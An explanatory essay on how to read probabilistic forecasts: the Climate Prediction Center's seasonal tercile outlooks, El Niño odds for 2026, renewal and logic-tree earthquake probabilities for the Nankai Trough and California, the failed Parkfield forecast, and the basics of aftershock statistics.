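The US Climate Prediction Center issues outlooks for three-month seasons around the middle of each month. Each percentage is the chance that a season's average temperature, or its total rain and snow, will fall in one of three categories at a given place. For winter temperature, the Center ranks the 30 winters of its base period, 1991–2020, and splits them into the coldest ten, the middle ten and the warmest ten. Each category, called a tercile, has a baseline chance of 33.3%.

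If Albany's winter temperatures in the base period followed a bell curve with an average of −3°C and a standard deviation of 1.5°C, the warmest third of winters would begin at about −2.4°C, only 0.6°C above the average. *Understanding NOAA's monthly and seasonal climate outlooks*, an explainer for the public, calls the top third "well above normal", which is a strong term, since few residents would notice that a winter near −2.4°C was warm.

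### A map that shows 40%

An outlook map shows only the most likely category and its chance. If the map gives Albany a 40% chance of an above-normal winter, the Center divides the remaining 60% between the other two categories by a fixed rule. The near-normal category keeps its 33.3%, which leaves 26.7% for below normal. The reasoning is that when the chance of one extreme rises, here by 6.7 points, the chance of the opposite extreme falls by the same amount.

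The rule would eventually reduce the chance of the opposite extreme to zero, so the Center never puts it below 3.3%. Once the favored category's chance passes 63.4%, any further increase comes out of the near-normal category instead, according to the National Weather Service's *A Guide to Interpreting Climate Prediction Center Products*.

The rule is a simplification, and it can be tested with a bell curve of possible winter temperatures. If the curve shifts towards warmth without changing its width, the chance of an above-normal winter determines the chances of a near-normal and a below-normal one.

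| Above normal | Near normal: the Center's rule | Below normal: the Center's rule | Near normal: shifted bell curve | Below normal: shifted bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33.3% | 26.7% | 33% | 27% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 31% | 19% |
| 60% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 27% | 13% |
| 70% | 26.7% | 3.3% | 22% | 8% |
| 80% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 16% | 4% |

At 40%, the rule and the bell curve give almost the same chance of a cold winter. At 60%, the bell curve gives twice the chance that the rule does, which could matter to a company deciding how much heating fuel to store.

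When near normal is the favoured category, the Center splits the remainder evenly, so a 40% chance of near normal leaves 30% each for above and below normal. The National Weather Service describes such forecasts as rare for whole months and seasons. Shifting the bell curve can't produce one, because any shift makes a near-normal winter less likely. The forecaster has to be more certain than usual and use a curve about 18% narrower than the climatological one. The outlook for the winter of 2026–27 nonetheless favours near-normal temperatures in parts of the Southeast, including Florida. El Niño tends to cool that region, but the recent trend has warmed it, and winters there were near normal during some of the strongest past El Niños.

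White areas on the map, labelled "equal chances", include places where no strong influence favours any outcome and places where strong influences compete and forecasters can't tell which will prevail. The Southwest in the winter of 2026–27 is closer to the second case, because past strong El Niños and the forecasting tools pointed to widely different temperatures there. The map shows both cases in white, although a season with strong competing influences may well turn out to be unusual.

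### How likely, and how warm

The 40% is the chance that the winter will be in the warmest third, not a measure of how warm it will be. On the map for February to April 2024, the Pacific Northwest was a darker orange than the Great Lakes because its chance of an above-normal season was 50–60% instead of 40–50%. Many readers would mistakenly take the darker color to mean a larger departure from normal.

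The same percentage can also represent very different amounts of warming. On the bell curve, a 40% chance requires a shift of about 0.18 standard deviations. That is less than a tenth of a degree where winter temperatures have a standard deviation of 0.5°C, but more than four-tenths where the standard deviation is 2.5°C. A dark colour over a tropical island may therefore represent less warming in degrees than a pale one over Minnesota.

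A season's temperature is the average of its daily means, so a warm winter can include severe cold. If two weeks of a 90-day winter are 6°C colder than normal and the other 76 days are 2°C warmer, the winter averages about 0.8°C above normal. The precipitation outlook combines rain and snow into one total, so a skier can't use it to tell how much snow to expect.

### The El Niño percentages of 2026

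Forecasters also give percentages for El Niño itself, an event in the ocean and atmosphere of the Pacific. The Climate Prediction Center's weekly briefing, *ENSO* (2026), defines El Niño by the Relative Oceanic Niño Index (RONI). ENSO stands for El Niño–Southern Oscillation, the cycle that includes El Niño and its cold opposite, La Niña. The index starts with how far the sea surface temperature is from average in a stretch of the equatorial Pacific between 170°W and 120°W. The Center subtracts the average departure for the whole tropics, rescales the result so that it varies as much as the original measure, and averages it over three months. El Niño corresponds to an index of +0.5°C or more and La Niña to −0.5°C or less. To count as a full episode in the historical record, either must last at least five overlapping three-month seasons.

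The index was 2.0°C for August to October 2026, four times the threshold, so the *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* (2026) from WMO, the United Nations weather agency, gives a nearly 100% chance of El Niño conditions through January–March 2027. The chance falls to 90% for February–April and 80% for March–May, and the remaining 10% and 20% are the chances of neutral conditions.

The chance of a record El Niño is much less settled. The Center defines a record as a three-month index of at least 2.5°C, which would exceed every event since 1950. The table shows how the forecast for October–December changed.

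| Issued in 2026 | Chance of a record in October–December |
|---|---|
| August | 69% |
| September | 75% |
| October | 83% |
| November | about 60% |

Climate.us' *An illustrated guide to 100 percent chance of El Niño* (2026) reported the September figure, and the Climate Prediction Center's *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) of 8 October gave the next one. The *ENSO Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) of 12 November cut the figure to about 60%, whereas extending the earlier trend would have given about 90%. The Center's weekly readings between mid-October and the end of November were 2.4 or 2.5°C, almost exactly at the threshold, so small differences determine whether the season counts as a record.

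The forecasting models had consistently predicted stronger warming. In October, WMO's *Global Seasonal Climate Update for November-December-January 2026* (2026) put the sea temperature in the same region at about 3.8°C above average for November to January, with high confidence because the spread between forecast systems was narrow. On the Center's scale, which subtracts the warmth of the tropics as a whole, two forecasts made that month reached about 3.0 and 3.5°C. With November close to 2.45°C, December and January would have to average about 3.3°C for the season to reach even the lower figure. The forecasts were probably too high as a group, which the narrow spread between them did not reveal.

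Even when El Niño is certain to occur, the winter weather in any one town is not. The Center says that a very strong event raises the chances of the usual effects but doesn't guarantee them. The El Niño percentage is the chance of the event itself, and the tercile percentages show how far it shifts the local odds.

### From model runs to a map

Weather agencies make seasonal ensembles with coupled models, which forecast the ocean and the atmosphere together. Each member starts from an estimate of the ocean's current state. The members' daily weather soon diverges, but nearly all of them keep the warm Pacific. Its effect on the averages becomes clear over many members.

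To count the members with a warm winter, forecasters need to know where the model's own warmest third begins, because over several months a model drifts towards its own climate, which may be a degree or two warmer or colder than the real one. They find out what is normal for the model by making reforecasts from the same date in each of 20 or 30 past years. Suppose the model's winters in Albany average −1°C, two degrees too warm, and its warmest third begins at −0.4°C. A member with a winter of −0.8°C is then near normal, even though a real winter at that temperature would be well inside Albany's warmest third.

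Models drift and err in different ways, so forecasters combine them. The Center uses the North American Multi-Model Ensemble and a European counterpart from the Copernicus climate service, and it gives more weight to tools with better past records. One of its methods makes two local forecasts from each model and merges them. The first is the model's own local forecast, corrected using its past forecasts. The second converts the model's prediction for the tropical Pacific into local temperature or rainfall using past relationships. This helps because a model may predict the Pacific well but its effects on a place such as Ohio badly.

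The dynamical models cover only the first six seasons of each outlook. The Climate Prediction Center based its October 2026 outlooks for April–June 2027 onwards on a statistical tool with two inputs, the expected state of the Pacific and the recent trend in temperature or rainfall.

Forecasters also use composites, which are averages over past El Niño or La Niña years. They work like analogues, but the years are matched only on the state of the Pacific. The samples are tiny. If a town was wet in six of eight strong El Niño winters, its composite chance is 75%, with a standard error of about 15 points. The few cases can also share some other feature. The very strong events of 1997–98 and 2015–16 both happened during the positive phase of the Pacific Decadal Oscillation, a slow pattern of temperatures in the North Pacific, and in 2026 the phase is negative. The October forecaster thought this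 would make little difference with such a strong El Niño, but we can't tell from two past cases whether he was right.

The forecaster's judgement can override the models. For the Southeast in late winter, the October models raised the odds of cold, in some cases strongly. The forecaster, Jon Gottschalck, judged that they overpredicted heavy rain and therefore made the days too cool. The statistical tools pointed to near- or above-normal temperatures, partly because nights have been warming, and he favoured near normal for much of the winter. In November 2025, during a weak La Niña, another Climate Prediction Center forecaster made the late-winter outlook for the Great Plains slightly colder than the models did because he expected at least one outbreak of Arctic air.

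The Center's percentages are highest where its forecasting tools agree. In October 2026, the models and the record of past El Niños both pointed to a wet winter in the Southeast, and the chance of above-normal precipitation exceeded 70% in parts of the far Southeast and northern Florida. Under the Center's rule, those places had a 3.3% chance of below-normal precipitation.

### How reliable the percentages are

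A 40% forecast adds little information even when it is perfectly calibrated. If a forecaster gave an above-normal season a 40% chance half the time and 26.7% the other half, and both were exactly right, her Brier score would be only 2% better than that of someone who always said 33.3%. By comparison, the National Weather Service's next-day rain forecasts had a skill of about 47% in winter. It would take more than 200 independent seasons to show convincingly that her 40% was better than 33.3%. Forecasters pool results from many places to get more cases, but neighbouring places have similar winters, so each added place contributes less than an independent case would.

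Livezey and Timofeyeva (2008), in *The First Decade of Long-Lead U.S. Seasonal Forecasts*, checked the Climate Prediction Center's early outlooks and found that nearly all the skill came from strong El Niño and La Niña events and from long-term trends. Without a strong event, the precipitation outlooks had hardly any skill.

Weisheimer and Palmer (2014), in *On the Reliability of Seasonal Climate Forecasts*, graded ECMWF's seasonal system from 1 to 5. They grouped reforecasts of temperature and rainfall for regions around the world by the forecast chance of a season in the upper or lower third, then fitted a line to how often such seasons followed. A line as steep as the diagonal of a reliability diagram meant the forecasts were perfectly reliable and got a 5. Lines that rose less steeply got a 4 or a 3. A flat line got a 2, because the event was no more frequent after a 60% forecast than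 after a 20% one. A line that sloped downwards got a 1, which they called "dangerously useless", because the event became rarer as its forecast chance rose.

The grades varied widely by region and variable, and forecasts of summer rainfall in northern Europe scored exceptionally badly. Two percentages from the same system can thus deserve very different amounts of trust, and a farmer can't tell from the map alone how much to trust either one. The tested system is no longer in use, so the individual grades are out of date, but the case for checking each region and variable separately still holds.

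### When the real winter is more predictable than the model's

Most unreliable ensembles are overconfident, but seasonal forecasts of the winter North Atlantic Oscillation can be underconfident, a fault known as the signal-to-noise paradox. The oscillation largely determines whether northern Europe has a mild, stormy winter or a cold, still one. Scaife and colleagues (2014) found a correlation of 0.62 between the average of 24 members and the observed oscillation over 20 winters in *Skillful Long-Range Prediction of European and North American Winters*. The members varied so much around their common signal that the correlation should have been much lower.

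Because of the paradox, a forecaster who only counts ensemble members will understate how far the odds have shifted. Suppose the average of a very large ensemble has a correlation of 0.2 with any one member and 0.6 with real winters. In a year when that average is one standard deviation above its usual value, about 41% of the members will be in the upper third, but the real chance of an upper-third winter is about 58%.

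Forecasters can correct this by averaging many members to reduce the noise, then scaling up the remaining signal to fit past winters. In the same example, the average's correlation with the real winters would be about 0.33 with 10 members, 0.42 with 24 and 0.54 with 100. But the size of the correction is uncertain because it depends on a short record. With only 20 winters, an observed correlation of 0.62 is consistent with a true correlation between about 0.25 and 0.83. If the true correlation is near the bottom of that range, much of the paradox could be luck.

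### The shifting baseline

The three categories are equally likely only in a climate like that of 1991–2020. The middle of that period was about 20 years ago, so if a place has been warming by 0.3°C a decade, its average season is now about 0.6°C warmer than the base period's. Where summers typically vary by 0.9°C, this warming alone raises the chance of an above-normal summer to about 59% and lowers the chance of a below-normal one to about 14%, without considering Pacific conditions or model forecasts. The same warming has less effect where seasons vary more. The chance of an above-normal winter is about 49% where winters vary by 1.5°C and 42% where they vary by 2.5°C.

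The Climate Prediction Center measures the trend as the average of the latest 15 years minus the average for 1991–2020. In its December 2025 outlook, it found the trend strong enough to raise the chance of above-normal temperatures past 50% across much of the West and Northeast, in seasons from April–June to October–December 2026. Much of the north-central United States had equal chances of above-, near- and below-normal temperatures through the summer, because trends there were weak.

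Averaging 15 years smooths out chance variations but lags behind steady warming. The middle of 2011–2025 is 2018, and by then the place in the example had warmed by less than 0.4°C from the base period. The Center's measure would therefore put the chance of an above-normal summer at about 49% instead of 59%. A shorter average would be more up to date, but a few unusual summers could distort it.

The trend also makes skill scores look better. Someone who forecast "above normal" everywhere, every summer, would beat the 33.3% baseline without knowing anything about the coming season. Comparing seasonal forecasts with a baseline made from recent years would be a fairer test.

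Changing the base period changes the percentages even if the expected weather stays the same. The Center adopted 1991–2020 in May 2021, following the WMO convention of using the latest three complete decades. If it moves to 2001–2030 in the early 2030s, "normal" at the place in the example will become 0.3°C warmer. A summer with a 50% chance of being above normal on the old base would have about a 37% chance on the new one. A reader comparing the two maps might conclude that the forecasters now expected cooler weather.

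## Earthquake probabilities over decades

Weather forecasters run a model forward from the present. To do the same for earthquakes, seismologists would need to know the stress at every point on a fault and how much each point can bear before it slips. Nobody can measure either well enough, because faults break kilometres underground. In the Nankai Trough, where the Philippine Sea plate slides under Japan by a few centimetres a year, most of the fault is also under the sea. Instruments can measure how fast the ground is deforming, but seismologists cannot tell from this how close the fault is to breaking.

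Seismologists can use physical models of faults to simulate long and varied sequences of earthquakes. But the Earthquake Research Committee, a Japanese government panel, concluded in its evaluation of the Nankai Trough, *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について* (2025), that neither the historical record nor present measurements can narrow these sequences down to one. If each member of an ensemble could start at any point between two earthquakes, counting the members that produce an earthquake would give little more than the long-run rate. Seismologists therefore estimate that rate directly, and some then adjust it for the time since the last earthquake.

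### A constant rate

The simplest assumption is that earthquakes happen at random, at a constant average rate of *r* per year. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. The chance of at least one earthquake in *t* years is

1 − e^(−*r* × *t*)

Seismic hazard maps commonly show the level of shaking that the ground at each place has a 10% chance of exceeding in 50 years. The formula converts this into a yearly rate and a return period:

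*r* = −ln(1 − 0.10) ÷ 50 = 0.00211 per year

return period = 1 ÷ 0.00211 = 475 years

Dividing 50 years by 10% would give 500 years, which is slightly too long because strong shaking happens more than once in some 50-year periods. The 475 years is the average time between occurrences of strong shaking at one place, whichever fault causes it, not the time between earthquakes on any particular fault.

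If the rate is constant, the chance of an earthquake is the same a day after the last one as a century after it. Many seismologists doubt this, because the plates have to rebuild the strain that an earthquake releases. USGS's *Calculating the Earthquake Odds* gives the example of a fault that gains an inch of strain a year and releases 100 inches in each earthquake. At a constant rate, the chance is 1% every year. If the fault were perfectly regular, the chance would be 0% for 99 years and 100% in the hundredth. Real faults are somewhere between these two cases.

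### Allowing for the time since the last earthquake

In a renewal model, the chance of the next earthquake depends on the time since the last. The version that the Japanese committee uses assumes that strain builds up at a steady average rate, with random disturbances from things like smaller earthquakes nearby. When the strain reaches a fixed limit, the fault breaks and the strain falls back to its starting level. The intervals between earthquakes then follow a curve called the Brownian passage time distribution:

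*f*(*t*) = √(*μ* ÷ (2π × *α*² × *t*³)) × exp(−(*t* − *μ*)² ÷ (2 × *α*² × *μ* × *t*))

Here *μ* is the average interval and *α* is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their average. The smaller *α* is, the more regular the earthquakes are.

Let *F*(*t*) be the share of intervals that last no longer than *t* years. If *T* years have passed since the last earthquake, then

chance in the next 30 years = (*F*(*T* + 30) − *F*(*T*)) ÷ (1 − *F*(*T*))

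The denominator is the share of intervals that last longer than *T* years, and the numerator is the share that end in the following 30 years.

One of the committee's estimates for the Nankai Trough has an average interval of 117.4 years and an *α* of 0.20. By January 2025, 79 years had passed since the last earthquake. On this curve, 2.8% of intervals are shorter than 79 years and 39.2% are shorter than 109. The chance in the next 30 years is therefore (39.2 − 2.8) ÷ (100 − 2.8), or 37%. The table compares this curve with a constant rate.

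| Years since the last earthquake | Renewal model: chance in the next 30 years | Constant rate: chance in the next 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.6% | 23% |
| 79 | 37% | 23% |
| 117 | 77% | 23% |

The choice of model greatly affects the chance at every stage, and the renewal model can lower it as well as raise it. The renewal model also depends on the average interval and *α*, which seismologists have to estimate from a handful of earthquakes.

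### Two figures for the Nankai Trough

The committee forecasts an earthquake of magnitude 8 to 9 somewhere along about 700 km of the plate boundary. The eastern and western halves sometimes break together and sometimes up to about two years apart, which the committee counts as one event. Written records show nine events since 684, the last in 1944–46. The average gap between recorded events is about 200 years before 1361 and about 100 years after it, probably because documents about some early earthquakes have not survived. Traces of ground liquefied by shaking at several archaeological sites suggest an unrecorded earthquake in the 12th or 13th century.

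The earthquake of 1605 is also a problem because it may have come from a different source. People in Kyoto barely felt it, but it sent a tsunami over a long stretch of coast. The committee fitted the renewal model to five selections of events.

| Events used | Average interval | *α* | Chance in 30 years from January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine since 684 | 160 years | 0.39 | 8–20% |
| All since 684 except 1605 | 183 years | 0.36 | 1–10% |
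| All six since 1361 | 117 years | 0.20 | 20–50% |
| All since 1361 except 1605 | 151 years | 0.34 | 4–30% |
| The last three (1707, 1854, 1944–46) | 133 years | 0.34 | 6–40% |

The committee chose the third row because it believes the record has been complete since 1361 and regards the 1605 earthquake as part of the trough's natural variety. It accepts that the fourth row would be better if that earthquake turned out to be unrelated. The published 20–50% therefore depends heavily on how the 1605 earthquake is classified.

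Each range in the table reflects uncertainty about the average interval and *α*. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について* (2025), a summary from the committee's parent body, describes 100,000 calculations with different plausible values of both. Each calculation gives a 30-year probability, and the published range contains 70% of the results. The results for the third row average about 40%.

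The committee's other figure, 60–90% or higher, uses the size of past earthquakes as well as their dates. It comes from the time-predictable model. If strain builds up steadily and the fault always breaks at the same limit, a larger earthquake releases more strain, so the next one takes longer to arrive. At Murotsu, a harbour on the island of Shikoku, the sinking plate drags the land down between earthquakes, and each earthquake lifts it again. The amount of uplift serves as a measure of the strain released.

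The committee puts the harbour's uplift at 1.83 metres in 1707, 1.13 metres in 1854 and 1.02 metres in 1946. Dividing each of the first two uplifts by the wait that followed, 147 and 91 years, gives a sinking rate of about 12.4 mm a year in both cases. At that rate the harbour would lose 1.02 metres in 82 years, so the next earthquake would be due around 2028. The committee's full calculation combines this method with the random disturbances of the renewal model and allows for errors in the uplifts. It gives an average interval of 95.9 years and an average 30-year chance of about 70%.

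The older uplifts are very uncertain. For the 1707 earthquake, the family that looked after the harbour recorded its depth, which officials had measured with a pole. Historians disagree about which of two kinds of pole they used. One gives an uplift of 1.7 to 1.9 metres and the other 1.4 to 1.5. The family's record of the depth after the earthquake dates from about 50 years later. Another document gives 2.1 to 2.4 metres, but its writer was probably reporting what others had told him. The committee gave equal weight to four interpretations of these sources, which gave the uplift a standard deviation of about half a metre. Its earlier forecasts had ignored such errors.

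Even accurate uplift measurements might not justify the method, which uses three earthquakes at one harbour to represent the whole trough. Recent surveys show Murotsu sinking only 5 to 7 mm a year, and at that rate a drop of 1.02 metres would take 146 to 204 years. The committee notes that recent measurements may include movements unrelated to the locked fault. Researchers also disagree about whether the pattern holds for the Nankai earthquakes back to 684, and a study of small repeating earthquakes found that they did not follow it.

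### Why the committee did not merge the figures

Until September 2025, the committee's headline figure came from the time-predictable model alone. In January 2025 it changed from "70–80%" to "about 80%" as a matter of rounding. The calculated range had risen only from 74–81% to 75–82%, according to AFP's *Japan megaquake' probability up to 82%* (2025). The 2013 evaluation also included a figure of 10–30%, based only on the dates of past earthquakes, in its explanatory notes.

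Critics asked why the committee used a special method for the Nankai Trough when it used only the dates of past earthquakes for nearly every other offshore fault. The committee responded by publishing both results, saying that there are too few earthquakes to show which model is better. The two ranges don't overlap, and Science Japan's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025) warns against combining them into "20–90%". A single range would hide the gap between the two models' results.

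To merge the two models properly, the committee would have had to decide how likely each was to be right. With equal weights, their averages of 70% and 40% would combine to 55%. The committee was willing to weight conflicting documents about the 1707 uplift equally, but not the two models.

The committee recommends emphasising the higher figure when officials need a number, on the principle that people should act when in doubt. That is a judgement about safety, not evidence for the model behind the figure. The committee would prefer officials to quote its top danger category, which covers any offshore fault with a 30-year chance of at least 26% and so includes both figures.

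Neither figure is the chance of the worst case, a magnitude 9 earthquake that breaks the whole zone at once. The committee has found no evidence of such an earthquake in the last few thousand years, and thinks it is at least ten times rarer than the usual large ones.

The Earthquake Research Committee's *長期評価による地震発生確率値の更新について* (2026), the yearly update issued in January, left both 30-year ranges unchanged. With another year gone, the 10-year range from the dates-only model rose from 0.07–9% to 0.2–10%. The other model's 10-year range is almost 0% to 40%. It is so wide because the coming decade is fairly safe if the next earthquake is due in the 2040s rather than the 2020s.

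### Logic trees in California

In California, scientists combine rival models into a single percentage. In 1999, a USGS-organised working group of more than 100 scientists estimated a 70% chance, give or take 10 points, of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay region before 2030.

The group balanced plate movement against the slip that earthquakes produce. Part of the evidence came from displaced landforms, such as a buried stream channel on the San Gregorio Fault that has shifted about 1,000 feet in 80,000 years, or about a sixth of an inch a year. Geologists also dug trenches across faults. A trench in El Cerrito shows that the Hayward Fault has had between four and seven large earthquakes in 2,200 years, so the average interval could be from about 310 to 550 years.

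The group considered different readings of such evidence, different ways of dividing faults into segments, and different statistical models, and gave each option a weight. The result is a logic tree, in which each combination of choices is a branch. The probability of a branch is the product of the weights along it.

In an invented example, a fault last broke 140 years ago. Experts give a weight of 0.6 to an average interval of 150 years between earthquakes and 0.4 to an interval of 200 years. They give a weight of 0.3 to a constant-rate model and 0.7 to a renewal model with an *α* of 0.5.

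| Average interval | Model | Weight | Chance in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 years | Constant rate | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 18% |
| 150 years | Renewal | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 33% |
| 200 years | Constant rate | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 14% |
| 200 years | Renewal | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 22% |
| **Weighted average** | | 1.00 | 25% |

The experts would report 25%, with a range of 14 to 33%. If the region had four such faults that broke independently, the chance that at least one would break would be 68%. A regional percentage is therefore an area probability, and it can be high even if no single fault is likely to break.

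A logic tree resembles a weather ensemble, with branches in place of members. But ECMWF can adjust its members' spread after comparing thousands of forecasts with outcomes, whereas experts choose the weights in a logic tree with almost no outcomes to check them against. If all the branches share a mistake, their weighted average has it too.

The next reassessment gave a 62% chance for 2003–2032. According to USGS's *Earthquake Odds*, the figure could range from 37% to 87%, depending on the modeling choices. Scientists disagreed mainly about the effect of the great earthquake of 1906. Large earthquakes were common in the region in the late 1800s and then became rare, and scientists believe that the 1906 rupture relieved strain on most of the nearby faults. Some models imply that the quiet will last for some time and so give a lower than average chance. Models in which each fault breaks on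 a fairly regular schedule give a higher one.

Later statewide models put the chance at 63% for 2007–2036 and 72% for 2014–2043. The second, UCERF3, has 5,760 branches and allows a rupture to jump from one fault to another, which earlier models mostly ruled out. The rise from 62% to 72% therefore reflects changes in the models as well as the passing of time, and doesn't mean that scientists had seen the faults come closer to breaking.

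### The Parkfield forecast

Parkfield, a village on the San Andreas Fault in central California, had earthquakes of about magnitude 6 in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of about 22 years apart. In 1985, USGS scientists forecast that the next one would come around 1988, with a 95% chance of it happening before 1993. LibreTexts' *Forecasts Instead of Predictions (The Parkfield Experiment)*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes a forecast like this, which gives an area a higher statistical chance of an earthquake, from a prediction that one will strike within particular hours, days or weeks.

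The USGS installed instruments throughout the Parkfield area, but the prediction window closed without an earthquake. *A Clarification, Correction, and Updating of Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Scenarios* (Lindh and Lim, 1995) shows that in 1995 USGS scientists were still revising their plans for responding to signs of one. The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than 11 years after the window closed. It had the expected size and broke the expected part of the fault.

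The forecasters had been too confident about how regular the earthquakes were. The intervals were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. The forecasters treated the 1934 earthquake as early and left it out when they fitted a regular schedule to the dates. All five intervals together have a standard deviation of about 7 years and an *α* of 0.33. A renewal model with those values gives about a 65% chance of an earthquake between the start of 1985 and the start of 1993, instead of 95%.

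Even that model would have given only about a 4% chance that the wait would last until September 2004. Five intervals are too few to show whether this was bad luck or the model was wrong. The Nankai figure of 20–50% is also based on five intervals, and its *α* of 0.20 assumes that earthquakes there recur considerably more regularly than they did at Parkfield.

### What 0.7 ± 0.1 could mean

In *What is the Chance of an Earthquake?* (2009), the statisticians Freedman and Stark examined the 1999 San Francisco forecast and concluded that no standard interpretation of probability fits it. Stark goes through the possible interpretations again in *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain* (2022).

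The oldest interpretation of probability defines it by equally likely outcomes. A die has six similar faces, so each has a one in six chance of landing up. An earthquake either happens by 2030 or doesn't, but nothing about the faults makes those two outcomes equally likely, so this interpretation can't produce a probability of 70%.

The frequency reading has the same difficulty here as it does for rain on a single Wednesday, because the years from 2000 to 2030 happen only once. One could count later 30-year periods as further trials, but the faults would be in a different state by then.

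Stark objects that the degree-of-belief reading changes the subject from physics to psychology. It may suit a person deciding on her own bets, but it gives other people no reason to share her belief. It also makes the ± 0.1 hard to interpret, because it is unclear what a margin of error on a person's own betting price would mean. The margin makes more sense as a measure of how much the branches of the logic tree disagree.

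The remaining interpretation treats the 70% as a number inside a model. Freedman and Stark preferred this interpretation, according to Minimally Sufficient's *What is the chance of an earthquake* (2018), a blog post by a statistics reading group. Stark treats such a model as a set of empirical commitments, because data can contradict what it implies. For example, the usual model of a fair coin implies that it lands the same way up as it started half the time. Researchers have estimated that this happens about 51% of the time, so the model is slightly wrong. Checking the San Francisco model in this way would take many large earthquakes, and the region has had very few.

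Stark adds that measurements alone can't produce a probability, and he credits Freedman with the remark that nobody can pull a rabbit from a hat without first putting one in. The speed of the plates and the slip on the faults are rates. To get the 70% from them, a forecaster has to assume that something is random, such as the timing of earthquakes in a Poisson process or the disturbances in the Brownian model.

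Freedman and Stark considered both the estimate and its margin of error shaky. They advised people in the Bay Area to largely ignore the number and take sensible precautions anyway, since large earthquakes will certainly happen there again.

Much of this argument also applies to rain, except that forecasters have thousands of past rain percentages to check. The lack of tests is therefore the strongest part of Freedman and Stark's case, and seismologists who defend long-term forecasts have mostly tried to answer that part.

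### A frequency that data can contradict

The seismologists Marzocchi and Jordan (2014), in *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems*, argue that tests can do more than pessimists think. They first ask experts to specify a set of past and future observations that the experts consider exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter. The set might be the years at one town, each marked by whether the shaking exceeded a certain level. By de Finetti's theorem, the experts must then believe that the share of years with strong shaking would settle at some value in the long run.

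This separates two kinds of uncertainty. The long-run share describes the natural variability of earthquakes, and nobody knows its exact value. The experts' uncertainty about that value is a matter of belief, which they can express by assigning probabilities to a range of values, as in the weighted branches of a logic tree. Data can then show whether the true share lies within the range the experts considered plausible. If it doesn't, the whole set of models has a fault, which Marzocchi and Jordan call an ontological error.

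Suppose the experts' branches give an average yearly chance of 4%, mostly between 1 and 8%, that a town will have strong shaking. In 50 years they would expect about two years with strong shaking. Four or more would happen about 17% of the time, so four would not be a reason to reject the models. Seven or more would happen only about 1.7% of the time, and would suggest that the true share of such years was higher than nearly all the values the experts had allowed for. If the experts had been sure of exactly 4%, the chance of seven or more would have been only 0.4%, so stating their uncertainty makes the models harder to reject.

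Marzocchi and Jordan recommend testing the experts' range as it stood before the new data came in. A range adjusted to fit the data would nearly always pass the test.

This gives a long-term percentage a meaning that is partly a frequency and partly a belief, which answers the objection that such numbers are meaningless. But it relies on the experts' judgement about which cases are exchangeable. In a renewal model, the chance of an earthquake rises with the time since the last one, so the years at a single fault aren't exchangeable, and the experts would have to group them by that time. The San Francisco forecast will also have only one outcome by 2030, so seismologists can test the method behind it only on other data, such as smaller earthquakes, weaker shaking or many faults at once.

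### The long-term tests so far

Most of the data for testing earthquake forecasts come from small earthquakes, which are much more common than large ones. In California, a constant-rate model based on the locations of past earthquakes has outperformed other constant-rate models over 15 years, according to Bayona, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*. This result is evidence about large earthquakes only if they behave like small ones, and *Handling Uncertainty in Models of Seismic and Postseismic Hazards* reports that seismologists disagree about whether they do. It also notes that several recent large earthquakes struck regions that earlier forecasts had classed as low hazard.

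A few such surprises don't prove the maps wrong. *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations* describes simulations of many possible shaking histories, based on the same assumptions used to make a hazard map. Most histories were similar to the map, but some had far more or far less strong shaking than it showed, purely by chance. A real place has only one history, so if the shaking exceeds what the map showed, it is hard to tell whether the map was wrong or the place was unlucky. It is easier to tell for large areas and for those with many earthquakes.

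Another way to check a model is to calculate the probability it would have given before past earthquakes. The Japanese committee calculated the 30-year chance just before the earthquakes of the 1940s, and got 40–70% from the dates alone and 70–90% or higher with the uplifts. These results were not an independent test, because the committee had fitted both models to a record that included those earthquakes.

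The closest thing to a fair test of renewal forecasts used many faults at once. In 1989 the seismologist Stuart Nishenko published probabilities of large earthquakes for nearly 100 stretches of plate boundary around the Pacific, with higher chances where more time had passed since the last one. The seismologists Yan Kagan and David Jackson checked the forecasts after five years and found that significantly fewer of the expected earthquakes had happened than the probabilities implied. The result counted against Nishenko's forecasts, which also assumed that each stretch tends to repeat an earthquake of a typical size, but it doesn't rule out renewal models with more variable earthquakes. It also shows that seismologists can test long-term percentages within a few years if they publish enough of them in advance.

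## Aftershock probabilities over days and weeks

Seismologists can forecast earthquakes much better in the week after one strikes than in the decades before. Aftershocks are numerous and follow two simple rules, so forecasters can learn from many past cases and check their forecasts against many outcomes. When a magnitude 5.0 earthquake struck off Manhattan Beach, in Los Angeles County, on 28 November 2026, the USGS was able to publish percentages that day for the chance of further earthquakes.

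### Two rules for aftershocks

Omori's law comes from the Japanese seismologist Fusakichi Omori, who studied the aftershocks of an 1891 earthquake in central Japan. As sisma's *Aftershocks, Liquefaction and Other Earthquake Hazards Explained* (2026) recounts, he found that their rate falls roughly in proportion to one over the time since the main earthquake, or mainshock. Tokuji Utsu later added an exponent to allow for faster or slower declines:

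aftershocks per day = *K* ÷ (*t* + *c*)^*p*

Here *t* is the number of days since the mainshock, and *K* measures how productive the sequence is. The constant *c*, usually a small fraction of a day, keeps the rate from being infinite at the start. The exponent *p* is close to 1, so the rate after ten days is about a tenth of the rate after one day. This decline is slow enough that about as many aftershocks occur between day 10 and day 100 as between day 1 and day 10.

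Under the other rule, the Gutenberg–Richter law, the number of earthquakes of at least magnitude *M* is proportional to 10^(−*b* × *M*), with *b* close to 1, so earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. USGS scientists stress that the rate of aftershocks falls with time but their magnitudes do not. A large aftershock can therefore come late, although it becomes less likely over time.

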